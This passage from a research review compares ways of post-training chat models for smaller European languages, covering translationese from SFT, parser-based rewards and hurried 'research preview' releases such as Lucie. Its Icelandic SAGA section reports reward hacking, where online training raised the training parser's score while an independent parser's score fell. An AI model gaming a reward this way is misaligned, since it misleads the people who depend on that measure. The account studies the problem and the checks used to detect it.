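| Intact sentences against ones with swapped or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The model preferred the natural wording in 110 of the 134 pairs before SFT and in only 80 afterwards. Its handling of basic sentence structure hardly changed, so a team that tested only grammar would have missed the decline.

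During AI Sweden's extra training, Llama 3's preference for natural wording also approached its final level later than any other skill in the comparison. Its score on sentence structure was already close to its final level before that training began.

Kunz repeated the experiment with two very small models and asked Gemma, the translating model, for Swedish that was as natural as possible. A sample of twenty translated conversations looked reasonable, with little obvious translationese. SFT on the full set still left both small models performing at chance, and most of the loss came early in training. Reading a small sample of translations is therefore a weak safeguard.

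These results come from the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made sentences, not from answers they wrote. Kunz also had no model fine-tuned on native Swedish for comparison, and suspects that the formal, technical style of instruction data explains part of the decline. Still, the damage people feared from preference optimisation appeared here after SFT alone.

### Norwegian training without translated answers

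Samuel and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, asked native speakers to read what models wrote. They worked with Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian, which had no instruction set written by native speakers. Their base model, NorMistral 11B, was a version of Mistral Nemo 12B with further pretraining on Norwegian text. They trained it as follows:

1. They ran SFT for one pass over 1,000 English conversations, just enough to teach the model to answer requests.
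2. They gave it Norwegian translations of requests from an English dataset, and it wrote eight answers to each.
3. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which also saw a human-written English answer for reference.
4. They updated the model so that answers scoring above the average of their group became more probable and the others less so, with a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting point.

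For the fourth step they converted each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four of the eight answers score 5 and four score 7, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. This method is online, on-policy preference optimisation, which takes far more computing time than DPO. Training used translated requests but never taught the model to imitate translated answers.

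For comparison, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, after its English SFT, on the dataset's answers, which the 72-billion-parameter version of Tower+ had translated into Norwegian. They also included the judge model in the comparison. Five students, all native speakers, compared the three models' answers to 100 requests, which made 300 pairs. They were told to judge only how natural and correct the Norwegian was, not whether the content was true. The answer that more students preferred won the pair, and a tie gave each model half a point.

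The on-policy model scored 67.5 per cent against the model with translated SFT and 91.8 per cent against its own judge. The first figure counts ties as half a win, so the on-policy model won about half of those comparisons, tied about a third and lost about a sixth. SFT on good translations had therefore done only limited damage to the Norwegian, leaving occasional errors such as *på en natt i mai* for "on one night in May", which should be *en natt i mai*, without the preposition.

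The translated-SFT model also beat Mistral Nemo in 87.5 per cent of comparisons. NorMistral's extra pretraining on Norwegian probably accounts for much of that lead, although Mistral has not published how it trained its chat model. Pretraining on native text may matter more to fluency than the choice between these two post-training methods.

Using human readers for every further experiment was too expensive, so Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer. They trained it on corrected essays by learners of Norwegian and on sentences translated into English and back. When the student readers had a clear favourite, its scores matched their choice 85.5 per cent of the time. On its scale of 0 to 100, the on-policy model scored 92.2, the translated-SFT model 85.7 and Mistral Nemo 65.3.

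Translation quality strongly affected fluency after SFT, which ranged from 85.7 when the data was translated with Tower+ to 68.2 with a small, older model. Tower+ came out only in 2025, so projects that translated their data in 2023 or 2024 may have harmed fluency more than this comparison suggests.

A small amount of translated text was enough to leave a mark. In one set of experiments, Samuel and colleagues varied only the short SFT stage that came before the on-policy training:

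| SFT before on-policy training | Fluency after on-policy training |
|---|---|
| 1,000 English conversations, one pass | 94.2 |
| The same, two passes | 93.2 |
| The same, four passes | 92.8 |
| The same conversations translated into Norwegian, one pass | 91.0 |

So even a thousand translated conversations lowered the score by about three points, and the preference stage that followed did not reverse the drop. The harm came from SFT rather than from preference optimisation, the usual source of worry. The students did not rate these versions, so it is uncertain whether a reader would notice the difference.

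### Why the judge's bad Norwegian did not spread

Mistral Nemo wrote much worse Norwegian than the model it was judging. To find out whether a more fluent judge would help, Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven other judges. The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, while the models trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between the judges' fluency and the trained models' fluency was 0.067, practically zero. The model trained with the least fluent judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 93.1.

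This is because a judge contributes only a numerical reward, and its own wording never enters the training data. Suppose the model gives a natural Norwegian phrase a probability of 0.2 and a literal translation from English 0.001, a ratio of 200 to 1. In the earlier formula for the best policy, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If answers with either phrase earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 200 to 1. The literal phrase becomes relatively more likely only if the judge systematically gives it a higher reward and the model writes it often enough for the judge to score it.

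SFT on a translation works the other way. The loss for a token is $-\log \pi$, so the natural phrase would add 1.6 nats and the literal one 6.9. If the translated answer contains the literal phrase, training raises its probability, and the push is strongest where the model assigns the wording the lowest probability. A model that has learned Norwegian well therefore gets its strongest updates where the translation is unnatural.

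An English-centred judge thus seems less dangerous than translated answers, and it can even help make the model answer in the right language. Before the on-policy stage, NorMistral sometimes answered short requests such as *Beskriv Eurovision* ("Describe Eurovision") in English, because its only SFT had been in English. The judge's instructions capped the score for an English answer to a Norwegian request at 2 out of 10, and after 50 training steps the model always replied in Norwegian. Fluency then stayed at about 93 for the rest of the run.

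There are reasons for caution. The scorer was built on NorMistral 11B, so it may share some of that model's tendencies, and the students read answers only from the model that Mistral Nemo had judged. The argument also assumes that the judge's scores do not favour unnatural wording, which a project with a poor measure of quality can't rely on.

### Grammar parsers and reward hacking

Many smaller languages have no preference data but have a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) used parsers to make preference pairs for Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Its main model was the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-SW3, the Swedish project's family of Nordic base models. Icelandic was the hardest case because it made up only 2.7 per cent of GPT-SW3's pretraining corpus and has many case and verb endings.

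The model received the first few words of an Icelandic sentence and wrote 16 continuations. The parser Greynir then checked them, and each received the reward

$$R = 0.8\,(0.5 + 0.5\,c\,s) + 0.2\,m,$$

where $c$ is the share of sentences that parse, $s$ is the quality of the parse and $m$ measures how varied the vocabulary is. A continuation with no valid sentence scored −1. The best continuation became the chosen one. The rejected one was a continuation that scored about two standard deviations below the average, which avoids the very worst outliers. DPO then used only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.15.

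If two one-sentence continuations both parse and have a diversity of 0.9, but their parse qualities are 0.7 and 0.5, they score 0.86 and 0.78, which is too close to make a pair. A continuation that fails to parse scores −1 and could form a pair with either. In one real example, the untrained model wrote *við vorum að fá okkur kaffi og spjallaði* ("we were getting coffee and chatted"), where the last verb is singular although "we" is plural. After training, it completed the same sentence with correct verb forms.

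A model could learn to produce sentences that Greynir accepts without writing better Icelandic, so Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also used Stanza, a second parser not used in training. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which each parser found at least one valid sentence.

| Icelandic model | Training parser | Independent parser |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 70.4 | 75.8 |
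| DPO on static pairs | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO, online | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Score-conditioned DPO, online | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| SAGA, DPO on the model's own continuations | 88.7 | 80.3 |

SAGA's gain of 4.5 points on the independent parser amounts to 18 continuations out of 400, and the average gain over three runs was 3.3 points. Native speakers' judgements are stronger evidence. Three speakers compared each of 43 pairs and preferred SAGA in 80 per cent of judgements excluding ties, or 64 per cent of all judgements. In Danish, the figure excluding ties was 69 per cent. Norwegian readers showed no preference, but they judged a different model whose grammar was already close to perfect.

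The Icelandic readers also rated each text from 1 to 5. Fluency scores rose by half a point, but grammar scores hardly rose, which is odd for a method that rewards grammar. The texts were all continuations of sentences, so the study doesn't show how SAGA would affect a chat model's answers. SAGA also reduced the share of exact answers on an Icelandic reading test from 24.5 to 14.3 per cent.

The static pairs set clean sentences against deliberately corrupted ones. DPO on them lowered the training-parser score by more than 10 points, while the independent parser's score improved very slightly. Because the pairs contained no translations, this result isn't evidence about the effects of translationese. But when Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues ran plain DPO on the model's own continuations, without their usual filters, both parser scores rose to over 80 per cent. The advantage therefore came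 mainly from using the model's own text for both halves of each pair.

With both online methods, the training-parser score rose while the independent score fell below its starting point. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues call this reward hacking. The evidence for GRPO is weak, because its one-point fall represents only four continuations. The evidence is stronger for score-conditioned DPO, which gives more weight to pairs with a high-scoring chosen answer. Its independent score fell four points while its training-parser score rose twelve. However, Stanza was trained on Icelandic prose from the 10th to 18th centuries, so it may have rejected some sentences only because they were modern.

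Offline training could also damage the language. Without the vocabulary term in the reward, 98.5 per cent of the Danish model's continuations still parsed, but its perplexity on ordinary Danish text rose from 19.8 to 32.5. Replacing graded scores with pass-or-fail verdicts made the model's vocabulary much more repetitive. One Icelandic run with Microsoft's Phi-4 also showed signs of reward hacking, even though it used the full SAGA method.

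Samuel and colleagues also trained online but saw no decline in fluency. Their judge compared the whole answer with a good one, whereas a parser checks a narrow property that a model can satisfy with dull or repetitive text. What the reward measures may therefore matter more than whether training is online, although their model was also more than eight times as large.

Reward hacking is especially hard to catch in a small language because there are so few independent tests. If a project's only automatic test of Icelandic is the parser that supplies the reward, the score will rise whether or not the Icelandic improves. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues needed another parser and native readers to check whether it had improved. They also found that a second round of training made Icelandic worse as measured by both parsers, while Danish kept improving through four rounds, so a stopping rule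 that works for one language may fail for another.

### Who wrote the answers

The Swedish and Norwegian results suggest that the risk of damaging a language depends more on who wrote the training answers than on whether they are used for SFT or preference optimisation. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) make a broader comparison in *CroCo*, using two models. One was the updated EuroLLM-9B chat model, which had no preference stage until they added one with Danish government funding.

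They translated 20,000 English requests into six languages and had EuroLLM write 64 answers to each. They scored the answers with a reward model built on a multilingual base but trained only on English preferences, and used the scores to choose pairs for DPO. For comparison, they also ran SFT on translations of the dataset's own answers and, separately, on EuroLLM's highest-scoring answer to each request. The table shows how each method changed the average score on a set of tests in each language when they trained a separate model for each language.

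| Language | SFT on translated answers | SFT on EuroLLM's best answers | DPO on EuroLLM's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −5.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Dutch | −3.9 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| French | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| German | +0.4 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Italian | −7.6 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| Spanish | −2.9 | −1.7 | −1.3 |

SFT on translated answers lowered scores by an average of about 3.5 points, while SFT on EuroLLM's own answers lowered them by only 0.9. DPO then improved scores further, so the training stage also matters, but in this comparison the source of the answers made the larger difference. The exception was German, where SFT on translations did no harm.

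These tests cover reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar, not natural wording. Zhang and colleagues also used language models, but no human readers, to compare open-ended answers. The models rated the DPO version of EuroLLM higher in all the main languages and in Irish, Maltese, Galician and Welsh. These results make it more likely that an English-trained reward model would have been of some use for EuroLLM's smaller languages.

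DPO on preference pairs written by another model had little effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model in all the languages together, scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 points. SFT on the same Aya model's best answers lowered every score by at least 3.4 points. If text from another model were equally harmful in both stages, DPO should have done much worse.

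Many projects that stopped at SFT had therefore already accepted the risk of damaging the target language. For example, the SFT data for Airavata, and even for the human-data version of Lucie, included machine translations. Skipping preference optimisation could not protect a model from text it had already learned to imitate. This argument for skipping preference optimisation would suit a project such as GPT-NL much better, because people wrote its SFT answers in Dutch, but its developers gave other reasons.

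Avoiding translation doesn't remove all English influence, because a model can write unnatural French without translating anything. Guo and colleagues asked six open chat models to describe 3,722 subjects with Wikipedia entries in English, French and Chinese, then compared the distribution of words in the descriptions with that in the Wikipedia texts. On the scale they used, two samples of human writing differ by about 23 to 26 points. The best score in English was 23.3, close to the human level, but the best scores in French and Chinese were 28.7 and 33.3.

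Their measure of sentence structure does not follow this pattern. Llama 3.1, for example, was further from human writing in English than in French or Chinese, so some of the unnaturalness may come from how chat models write in general. To improve the models' Chinese, Guo and colleagues ran DPO on pairs in which a person had written the preferred answer and the rejected one was artificially altered. They report more natural Chinese with no loss on general tests. By their measures, offline DPO can make a model's writing in a language more natural when the pairs favour native writing.

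### Preference pairs made by translation

The Finnish and Hebrew teams used offline DPO on translated pairs, which most closely matches the original fear. There seems to be no published study in which native speakers rated a model's fluency before and after this training.

The mathematics of DPO gives some reason for optimism. For each pair, the update follows the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

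so training raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. If a machine translated both and used the same stiff phrase in the same context, the two effects on that phrase cancel. SFT has only the first term, so nothing holds the phrase back. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, that noise from translation affects both answers and leaves the difference between them informative. Their experiment can't confirm it for translated pairs, because they translated only the requests.

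In practice, the cancellation is incomplete, because two answers seldom share whole sentences and one may contain more translationese than the other. If a team translates a strong model's English answers and prefers them to answers that a local model wrote in Icelandic, the preferred answers will contain more of the unnatural wording, and DPO will promote it. The pairs that Dang and colleagues used mostly had the opposite bias, since the translated answer was usually the rejected one. A team could check for this by having a native speaker read 100 pairs and count how often the preferred answer sounds more like a translation.

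Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SambaLingo*, came close to testing this fear directly. They adapted Llama 2 to nine languages, including Thai, Hungarian and Slovenian, and ran DPO on a mixture of ten parts English preference data to one part machine-translated data. When they compared translated with human-written preference data in Russian, each won about half the time. But GPT-4 judged their chat models. Native speakers read only a few of its explanations, to check that it understood the texts, and did not rate how natural the answers sounded.

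A proper test would compare the same chat model after SFT, after DPO on translated pairs and after DPO on its own answers. Using 100 requests would give 300 comparisons, as many as in the Norwegian study. Five students there each worked 15 to 20 hours at 236 kroner an hour, so the reading cost about 18,000 to 24,000 kroner (roughly 1,500 to 2,000 euros).

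## Chat models released as research previews

Some projects justified releasing an unfinished chat model by saying that the base model was the product. Universities, companies and public bodies would fine-tune it for their own purposes, and the chat version would only show them what the base model could do. A demonstration has to follow instructions but doesn't need to be as polished as a commercial assistant, so preference optimisation could wait for a later version, as long as users knew it was missing.

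There are good reasons to put the base model first. Hunter (2025), who helped to build Lucie, points out that anyone who fine-tunes a large company's model inherits its biases and can study only the last stages of training. A country that wants to know what data its models learned from needs its own base model, and it can add a better chat model later.

A research preview can still include preference optimisation. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with RLHF when it launched the model as a research preview in November 2022. A team that skips this stage therefore needs a reason beyond the model being unfinished. For Lucie, the reason was a lack of labour.

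### Three disclaimers

Three projects stated in writing that their models were at an early stage. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Model Card* describes the 7B chat model as a way to demonstrate that the center's new base models can follow instructions. The Swallow team made a similar statement in tokyotech-llm's *Llama3 Swallow*, the card for the chat models it released in July 2024. Gouvert and colleagues did so in their paper on Lucie.

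| | Salamandra | Swallow | Lucie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "a first proof-of-concept" | "still in the early stages of our research and development" | "demonstrations of the foundation model in use" |
| What is missing | Alignment "through RLHF to filter or avoid sensitive topics" | Tuning "to ensure outputs align with human intent and safety considerations" | RLHF or DPO |
| Reason | None | None | Too little time and labour to collect the data |
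| Next step | More instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | None | Aligned versions, with more partners |

Only Gouvert and colleagues explain the omission. The Spanish and Japanese developers mention that their models are at an early stage and that the training is missing, but they don't say that the first is the reason for the second.

The Salamandra card presents RLHF as a filter for sensitive topics, which is only part of what preference optimisation does. Read literally, its wording would also fit a model trained with DPO. The *Salamandra Technical Report* rules this out by describing the chat models as "still unaligned with human preferences" and leaving alignment to future work. The card is more useful than the report for users, because it warns them that the model may produce harmful or inappropriate content.

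The Swallow disclaimer covers both base and chat models and doesn't specify a method or a consequence. It may also understate the training the chat models had received. The Swallow team combined SFT with Chat Vector, the weight-merging technique that the Cantonese developers also used. The team used Meta's chat model for the merge, so some of the effects of Meta's preference training probably carried over.

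Gouvert and colleagues do the most to lower expectations. They write that they never set out to build an all-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, and that they released chat versions because it is hard to judge a base model by talking to it. However, they posted the paper in March 2025, after the public had tried Lucie and mocked it.

### A closed preview in Sweden

According to *GPT-SW3*, the developers had used a preview differently, to learn about the models' flaws before deciding whether to release them openly. They first gave the weights only to organisations and individuals in Nordic language technology who wanted them for research. They checked each application by hand and used a licence adapted from the BigScience Responsible AI License, which forbids certain harmful uses.

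This phase lasted about six months and revealed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". The developers then published the weights under a slightly modified Apache 2 licence, which allows commercial use.

The result is only modestly reassuring, because researchers who have applied for access and stated a purpose are unlikely to try everything that thousands of curious strangers would. The release plan gives no number of testers and doesn't distinguish base from chat models, so it is unclear how much anyone tested the chat versions.

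The release plan doesn't mention preference optimisation either. The Swedish developers used the models' preview status to decide who should have access, and allowed only vetted researchers to use them during the trial. They never gave that status as a reason for leaving out preference optimisation.

### Lucie's two days online

Linagora, a French open-source software company, opened Lucie to everyone at once. It leads OpenLLM-France, a consortium that had won funding from France 2030, the government's investment plan. *Lucie 7B* (Lorré, 2025) gives the project's budget as 10.5 million euros over two years and dates its kick-off meeting to 21 January 2025. Two days later, on 23 January, Linagora opened a public chat site, lucie.chat. The trial was meant to last a month, according to Le Bonbon's *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025).

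Users soon began to share Lucie's answers on social media. *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (Guy, 2025) reports that Lucie said cow's eggs, also known as chicken's eggs, are a healthy and nutritious food. It also said that the square root of a goat is one and that 5 × (3 + 2) is 17. *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (Sugy, 2025) adds that Lucie said the holes in a Gruyère cheese weigh 10 to 20 grams, and that it would speak like Adolf Hitler if a user asked politely.

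The education ministry had made matters worse when its éduscol Lettres account announced on X that the first version of Lucie was open to the public and should be adapted for education during 2025. Many people concluded that French pupils would be using the chatbot within months. The developers replied that the ministry was not yet a partner in the project, but the confusion was understandable because the government had made educational use a condition of the funding.

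On Saturday 25 January, Linagora closed the site and published a statement describing Lucie as an academic research project. The company admitted that the launch had been premature and wrote, "We were carried away by our own enthusiasm." It had known that the "instruction phase" was only partial, but had wrongly thought that it could put the site online anyway. It also called Lucie's reasoning unsatisfactory and conceded that it should have told users about the model's limits.

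Linagora also said it had hoped to collect instruction data from the trial. This is plausible, because good French data was scarce. Lucie's developers had already trained it on the 26,436 French conversations in WildChat, a set of a million conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT. A popular French site could have produced a similar set of real requests and, if users had rated the answers, some preference data.

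Linagora planned to use data from its users to improve the model, but the model was not good enough to keep them. People trying to make a chatbot look silly also ask different questions from people who want help with a letter. A closed trial with a few hundred teachers would have avoided both problems. After the withdrawal, Linagora's general director, Michel-Marie Maudet, told Guy that the next test would be private.

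### Which mistakes could preference optimisation have prevented?

The arithmetic error needed a different remedy. Ignoring the brackets in 5 × (3 + 2) gives 17, which was Lucie's answer. Training on a preference pair that favours 25 over 17 would make the right answer to this question more likely. It would not help much with 6 × (4 + 3) unless the model already applied the rule for brackets correctly some of the time.

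Lucie's trouble with mathematics began in pretraining. Gouvert and colleagues tested the base model after each phase on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Phase of pretraining | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| Main phase | 8.4 |
| Training on longer texts | 6.7 |
| Final phase, with extra mathematics | 23.5 |

Lucie's developers suspect that the training data contained too little mathematics. The site presumably ran Lucie-7B-Instruct, the chat model released with the base model. They later replaced it with Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1, which solved about 43 per cent of the problems, nearly 20 points more than the base model. That was more than twice the score of any other mixture with model-written data that they had tried. The first chat model was trained on one of those other mixtures, so it can have solved no more than about 22 per cent, which is no better than the base model.

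The improvement in v1.1 came from SFT on better data, without any preference stage. DPO might even have made the arithmetic worse, as it did for Portugal's AMALIA. Online reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions can improve a model's mathematics, but it doesn't require preference data. Lorré suggests a simpler solution: letting the model call a calculator.

Preference optimisation might have helped with the questions about cow's eggs, the goat and the cheese, which all have false premises. Example answers nearly always accept the question as the user put it, so a model trained on them may learn to do the same. A judge can easily prefer an answer that explains that cows don't lay eggs to one that describes how the eggs taste, and enough comparisons of this kind could teach a model to question a premise. This probably wouldn't fix the problem completely, since Ouyang and colleagues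 found that InstructGPT still sometimes accepted false premises after RLHF. A team could also add such corrections to its SFT examples.

Preference optimisation is better suited to preventing Lucie's imitation of Hitler, which didn't come from a lack of knowledge. The objection is that Lucie did what the user asked when it should have declined or kept some distance. Judges can express that objection by preferring one answer to another. DPO made AMALIA safer in tests, although those tests covered more familiar dangers. Lucie's developers would still have had to decide which answers they wanted, because a history teacher might have a good reason to ask for a dictator's speech.

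Another complaint came from Sabatou, a National Rally member of parliament. In *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, a written question to the government published in February 2025, he objected that Lucie had no filters for sensitive historical subjects and defended communist regimes. He claimed that programmers had written this bias into the code, but he offered no evidence, and the more likely source is the text that Lucie learned from. Preference optimisation could have changed such answers, but only towards the views of whoever judged them.

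The Lucie affair is weak evidence that leaving out preference optimisation was a mistake. Most of the answers people laughed at were absurd factual claims or wrong calculations, such as 5 × (3 + 2) = 17. Preference optimisation might have made Lucie refuse to play Hitler, but it would have done little to correct the calculations. In its statement, Linagora blamed weak reasoning and incomplete instruction tuning.

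### Warnings that users did not see

The argument for releasing a preview depends on users knowing about its limits. Model cards are a poor way to tell them, because developers see the card when they download a model but people using a chat site normally don't. Linagora's admission that it should have informed users suggests that it had relied on people understanding what a research project is.

Guy reports that Linagora launched Lucie with the ambition of offering an alternative to models such as ChatGPT. In a statement of 3 January, the company had also presented Lucie's logo, inspired by Marianne and the actress Scarlett Johansson, and praised its "sovereign French personality". This publicity is hard to reconcile with the later explanation that nobody had meant to build a general assistant. The developers may well have had modest aims, but users knew only what the publicity had promised.

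A clear notice on the site would probably have softened the reaction. Even Sabatou excused all of Lucie's errors except its political answers. He accepted that repeated errors were normal for a model in testing and found Lucie no worse than its predecessors at the same stage.

But users can't tell from a warning which answers are wrong. The mistake about cow's eggs did no harm because everyone could see it. A pupil given the wrong date for a treaty, or a patient given the wrong dose, can't spot the error so easily, and being told that "this model may make mistakes" doesn't help them find it. The Salamandra card lets people use the chat models as general-purpose assistants provided that "the user is fully aware of the model's limitations". Even the developers could hardly meet that condition, since they can't know in advance every question their model will get wrong.

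An unfinished chat version can also mislead people about the base model it is meant to advertise. Lucie's base model did well in French for its size and beat Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on some multilingual tests, but the public remembers the chat version's answer about eggs. In June 2026, when the French prime minister announced a common chatbot for all state services, Antena 3's *Franţa investeşte 655 de milioane de euro în AI* (2026) recounted Lucie's withdrawal for Romanian readers.

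According to the Swallow model card, the 70B Swallow chat model beat Meta's chat model on an open-ended test of Japanese knowledge, by 0.60 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lost on the Japanese MT-Bench, which tests conversation, by 0.58 to 0.64. A company that judged the project by chatting with the model might have missed what the extra Japanese pretraining had achieved.

### Commercial licences and the missing work

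Salamandra's developers released their proof of concept under the Apache 2.0 licence and declared it suitable for research and commercial use. Lucie, including its chat models, has the same licence, according to the abstract of a talk by Lorré. Gouvert and colleagues mention "initial commercial deployments" with a partner company, Exaion, but do not specify which version of Lucie these deployments use.

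A licence sets out what people may do with a model and doesn't guarantee that the model is ready. Programmers have published unfinished software under permissive licences for decades, and few people object. But the Apache licence doesn't require a company to pass on the warnings in a model card, so a firm could build Salamandra into a customer-service chatbot and its customers would have no reason to suspect that they were talking to a proof of concept.

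The projects could instead have released the base model under Apache and the chat model for research only, as Germany's OpenGPT-X did with one version of Teuken, or opened access in stages, as in Sweden. Either choice would have restricted use of the chat model in keeping with the label "preview". It would also have made it harder for small companies to improve the chat model, which may be why the developers of Salamandra and Lucie decided against it.

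If a project leaves out preference optimisation but permits commercial use, someone else has to do that work or accept the risk. The Salamandra model card discourages production use without a proper risk assessment. With Swallow, another company stands between the project and some of its users, because NVIDIA offers the July 2024 70B chat model as a ready-made online service. NVIDIA describes it as a sovereign model "that understands regional nuances", and developers can call it with a few lines of code.

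The page with this code also includes the Swallow team's disclaimer. NVIDIA adds that it neither owns nor developed the model, and that developers should work with their "internal model team" to ensure it suits their industry and to deal with misuse. A bank may have such a team, but a town hall or school usually doesn't. The Swallow developers, NVIDIA and the customer can each reasonably expect one of the others to have aligned the model.

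NVIDIA last updated the page in May 2025, more than ten months after the model's release, and the models were still in "the early stages" according to the card. A preview with no end date or planned successor can stay in use indefinitely.

Passing the work on to users is also wasteful. By the earlier estimate, collecting preferences on the scale of Poland's PLLuM costs about 58,000 euros in judges' time. If ten organisations each did this for the same chat model, they would spend about 580,000 euros on judgements that the project could have bought once. Some repetition is useful because a school and a law firm want different things from an assistant, but both want it to question false premises and avoid dangerous advice. A national project is much better placed than its users to provide that.

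### What open release made possible

Releasing these models early was still defensible. Waiting for preference optimisation would also have delayed the base models, or at least any easy way to try them. Stakeholders who tested GPT-SW3 in applications told its developers that they needed models they could modify, fine-tune and run on their own machines. The developers expect this need to persist even if such models remain slightly weaker than the best commercial ones. For these users, an unfinished chat model with open weights can be more useful than a polished one that they can reach only through a company's website.

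Linagora similarly argues that models are a public good. In Alliancy's *L'open source accélère l'IA européenne, les GPU ralentissent sa souveraineté*, Maudet calls them digital commons and asks for free public access to computing power in return. This argument is strongest for the base model and its training data, which other teams can't easily recreate, and it doesn't require a public chat site with a national symbol as its logo.

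Public access can also correct exaggerated hopes, which the GPT-SW3 developers warn can grow when people can't examine a model for themselves. Lucie's launch confirmed this, since two days of public use revealed more about its weaknesses than weeks of publicity had. Linagora could have learned the same things with less harm by putting a notice on the site and starting with a smaller audience.

Salamandra's developers in Barcelona disclose in the model card that the model has not had preference optimisation, so companies that read the card know they have to test the model's answers on sensitive topics. The developers' technical report also has a chapter on bias and safety that covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. The chapter gives users more specific information than a general warning would.

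Outsiders sometimes add the missing preference-optimisation stage themselves. Zhang and colleagues were able to do this for EuroLLM-9B, without further work from the original developers, because the EuroLLM team had published the chat model's weights. But the chat model had been available for some time by then, and anyone who had already built a service on it would have had to replace the model to benefit.

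## Whether projects that deferred it came back to it

If a lack of judges really kept a team from preference optimisation, the team can be expected to add the stage once it finds judges or a way to do without them. Later releases are therefore evidence of whether the reasons teams gave were the real ones.

The test is fairly weak, because by 2025 a team might have added the stage simply because most new chat models had one. Suppose that 80 per cent of teams with a genuine obstacle add the stage within two years of overcoming it, and that 60 per cent of teams whose stated reason was not the real one add it in the same period. A reader who gave the stated reason even odds should then raise its probability to

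$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6} \approx 57\ \text{per cent}$$

if the team comes back, and lower it to $0.2/(0.2+0.4) \approx 33$ per cent if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but they show why the bare fact of a return settles little. It helps more to know when the team came back and where its preferences came from.

### From Salamandra to ALIA

In the *Salamandra Technical Report* of February 2025, the Spanish developers called the lack of alignment with human preferences "a major limitation of this project" and committed to working on it. The methods they had in mind included reward models, PPO, and both offline and online DPO. They planned to finish the 40B model first and then produce aligned versions. They did not explain why they had no aligned version yet. The closest they came was saying that time and budget had ruled out human evaluation of the models' safety.

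The 40B model became the centrepiece of ALIA, a family of public models for Spanish and Spain's co-official languages. The government had paid for all of ALIA with public money and had announced it a few weeks before the report (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, 2025).

ALIA's first chat version already had a preference stage. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* describes DPO on 403,000 pairs and calls this stage preliminary. The card is undated, but a catalogue entry, hapticpaper's *ALIA-40B Instruct* (2026), lists the model on 9 January 2026, so the team kept its promise within a year.

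It made the pairs without asking people to compare answers:

1. It assembled about 331,000 prompts on general helpfulness and 72,000 on safety. Slightly more than half of the helpfulness prompts were in English, and the others were in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The safety prompts grew out of examples written by human annotators.
2. A pool of 22 openly licensed models answered them. The pool ranged from a 2B Salamandra to the 685B DeepSeek-V3, and included EuroLLM-9B.
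3. DeepSeek-V3 rated the answers. Helpfulness answers received one overall rating, and safety answers received scores for how severe the harm was in each of several categories.
4. The team formed pairs from answers with different ratings.

The version of DeepSeek-V3 that judged the answers came out in March 2025, a month after the Salamandra report, and the five Qwen3 models in the pool followed in April. The team excludes any tool whose terms restrict reuse, so it could not have used GPT-4 as a judge. The lack of a strong judge with a permissive licence is therefore a plausible reason for the delay. But the end of the 40B model's pretraining, which freed people and GPUs, would explain the timing equally well, and the developers confirmed neither explanation.

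Computing time is a less likely explanation. Under the earlier estimate's assumptions, two passes over 403,000 pairs with a 40B model take about 180 H100-hours. Even if the true figure were thirty times higher, the run would have lasted three and a half days on the 64 GPUs the team used. A shortage of native judges doesn't explain it well either, since the team worked around it.

### Why the Spanish team cut its preference data

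The January 2026 version, numbered 2601, used 368,000 pairs, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* for that release. The card repeats a sentence from the first card saying that future versions will use human annotators to refine how the team generates and evaluates the data. It also still gives the old total of 403,000 prompts, so the team evidently copied this part of the text, which makes the promise weaker evidence of a plan than a new one would be.

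In May, Barcelona Supercomputing Center released version 2605 of ALIA-40b-instruct without a preference stage. The *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* for that version states that the model "has not yet undergone an alignment process, unlike previous versions", but doesn't explain why. A reader who saw only this card would have counted ALIA among the projects that postponed the stage.

The preference-optimisation stage returned in June. *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's card for the new version, puts the mixture at 73,000 pairs, although its tables add up to 70,114. The team says this is over 80 per cent smaller than the previous mixture, which matches the January figure, and that the smaller set is of substantially higher quality.

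Earlier ALIA models, both published and internal, also replaced the pool of 22 models from seven families as the source of the answers. One of them was the May version, which had no preference stage but helped write the preference data for its successor. The two versions went through SFT on nearly the same amount of data (712,213 and 713,619 conversations) and probably write alike, so the June pairs are closer to on-policy than the earlier ones. The team says it combined several ALIA models for a different reason, to make the answers more varied and avoid fitting the data to a single model family. This is puzzling because the new pool contains only one family.

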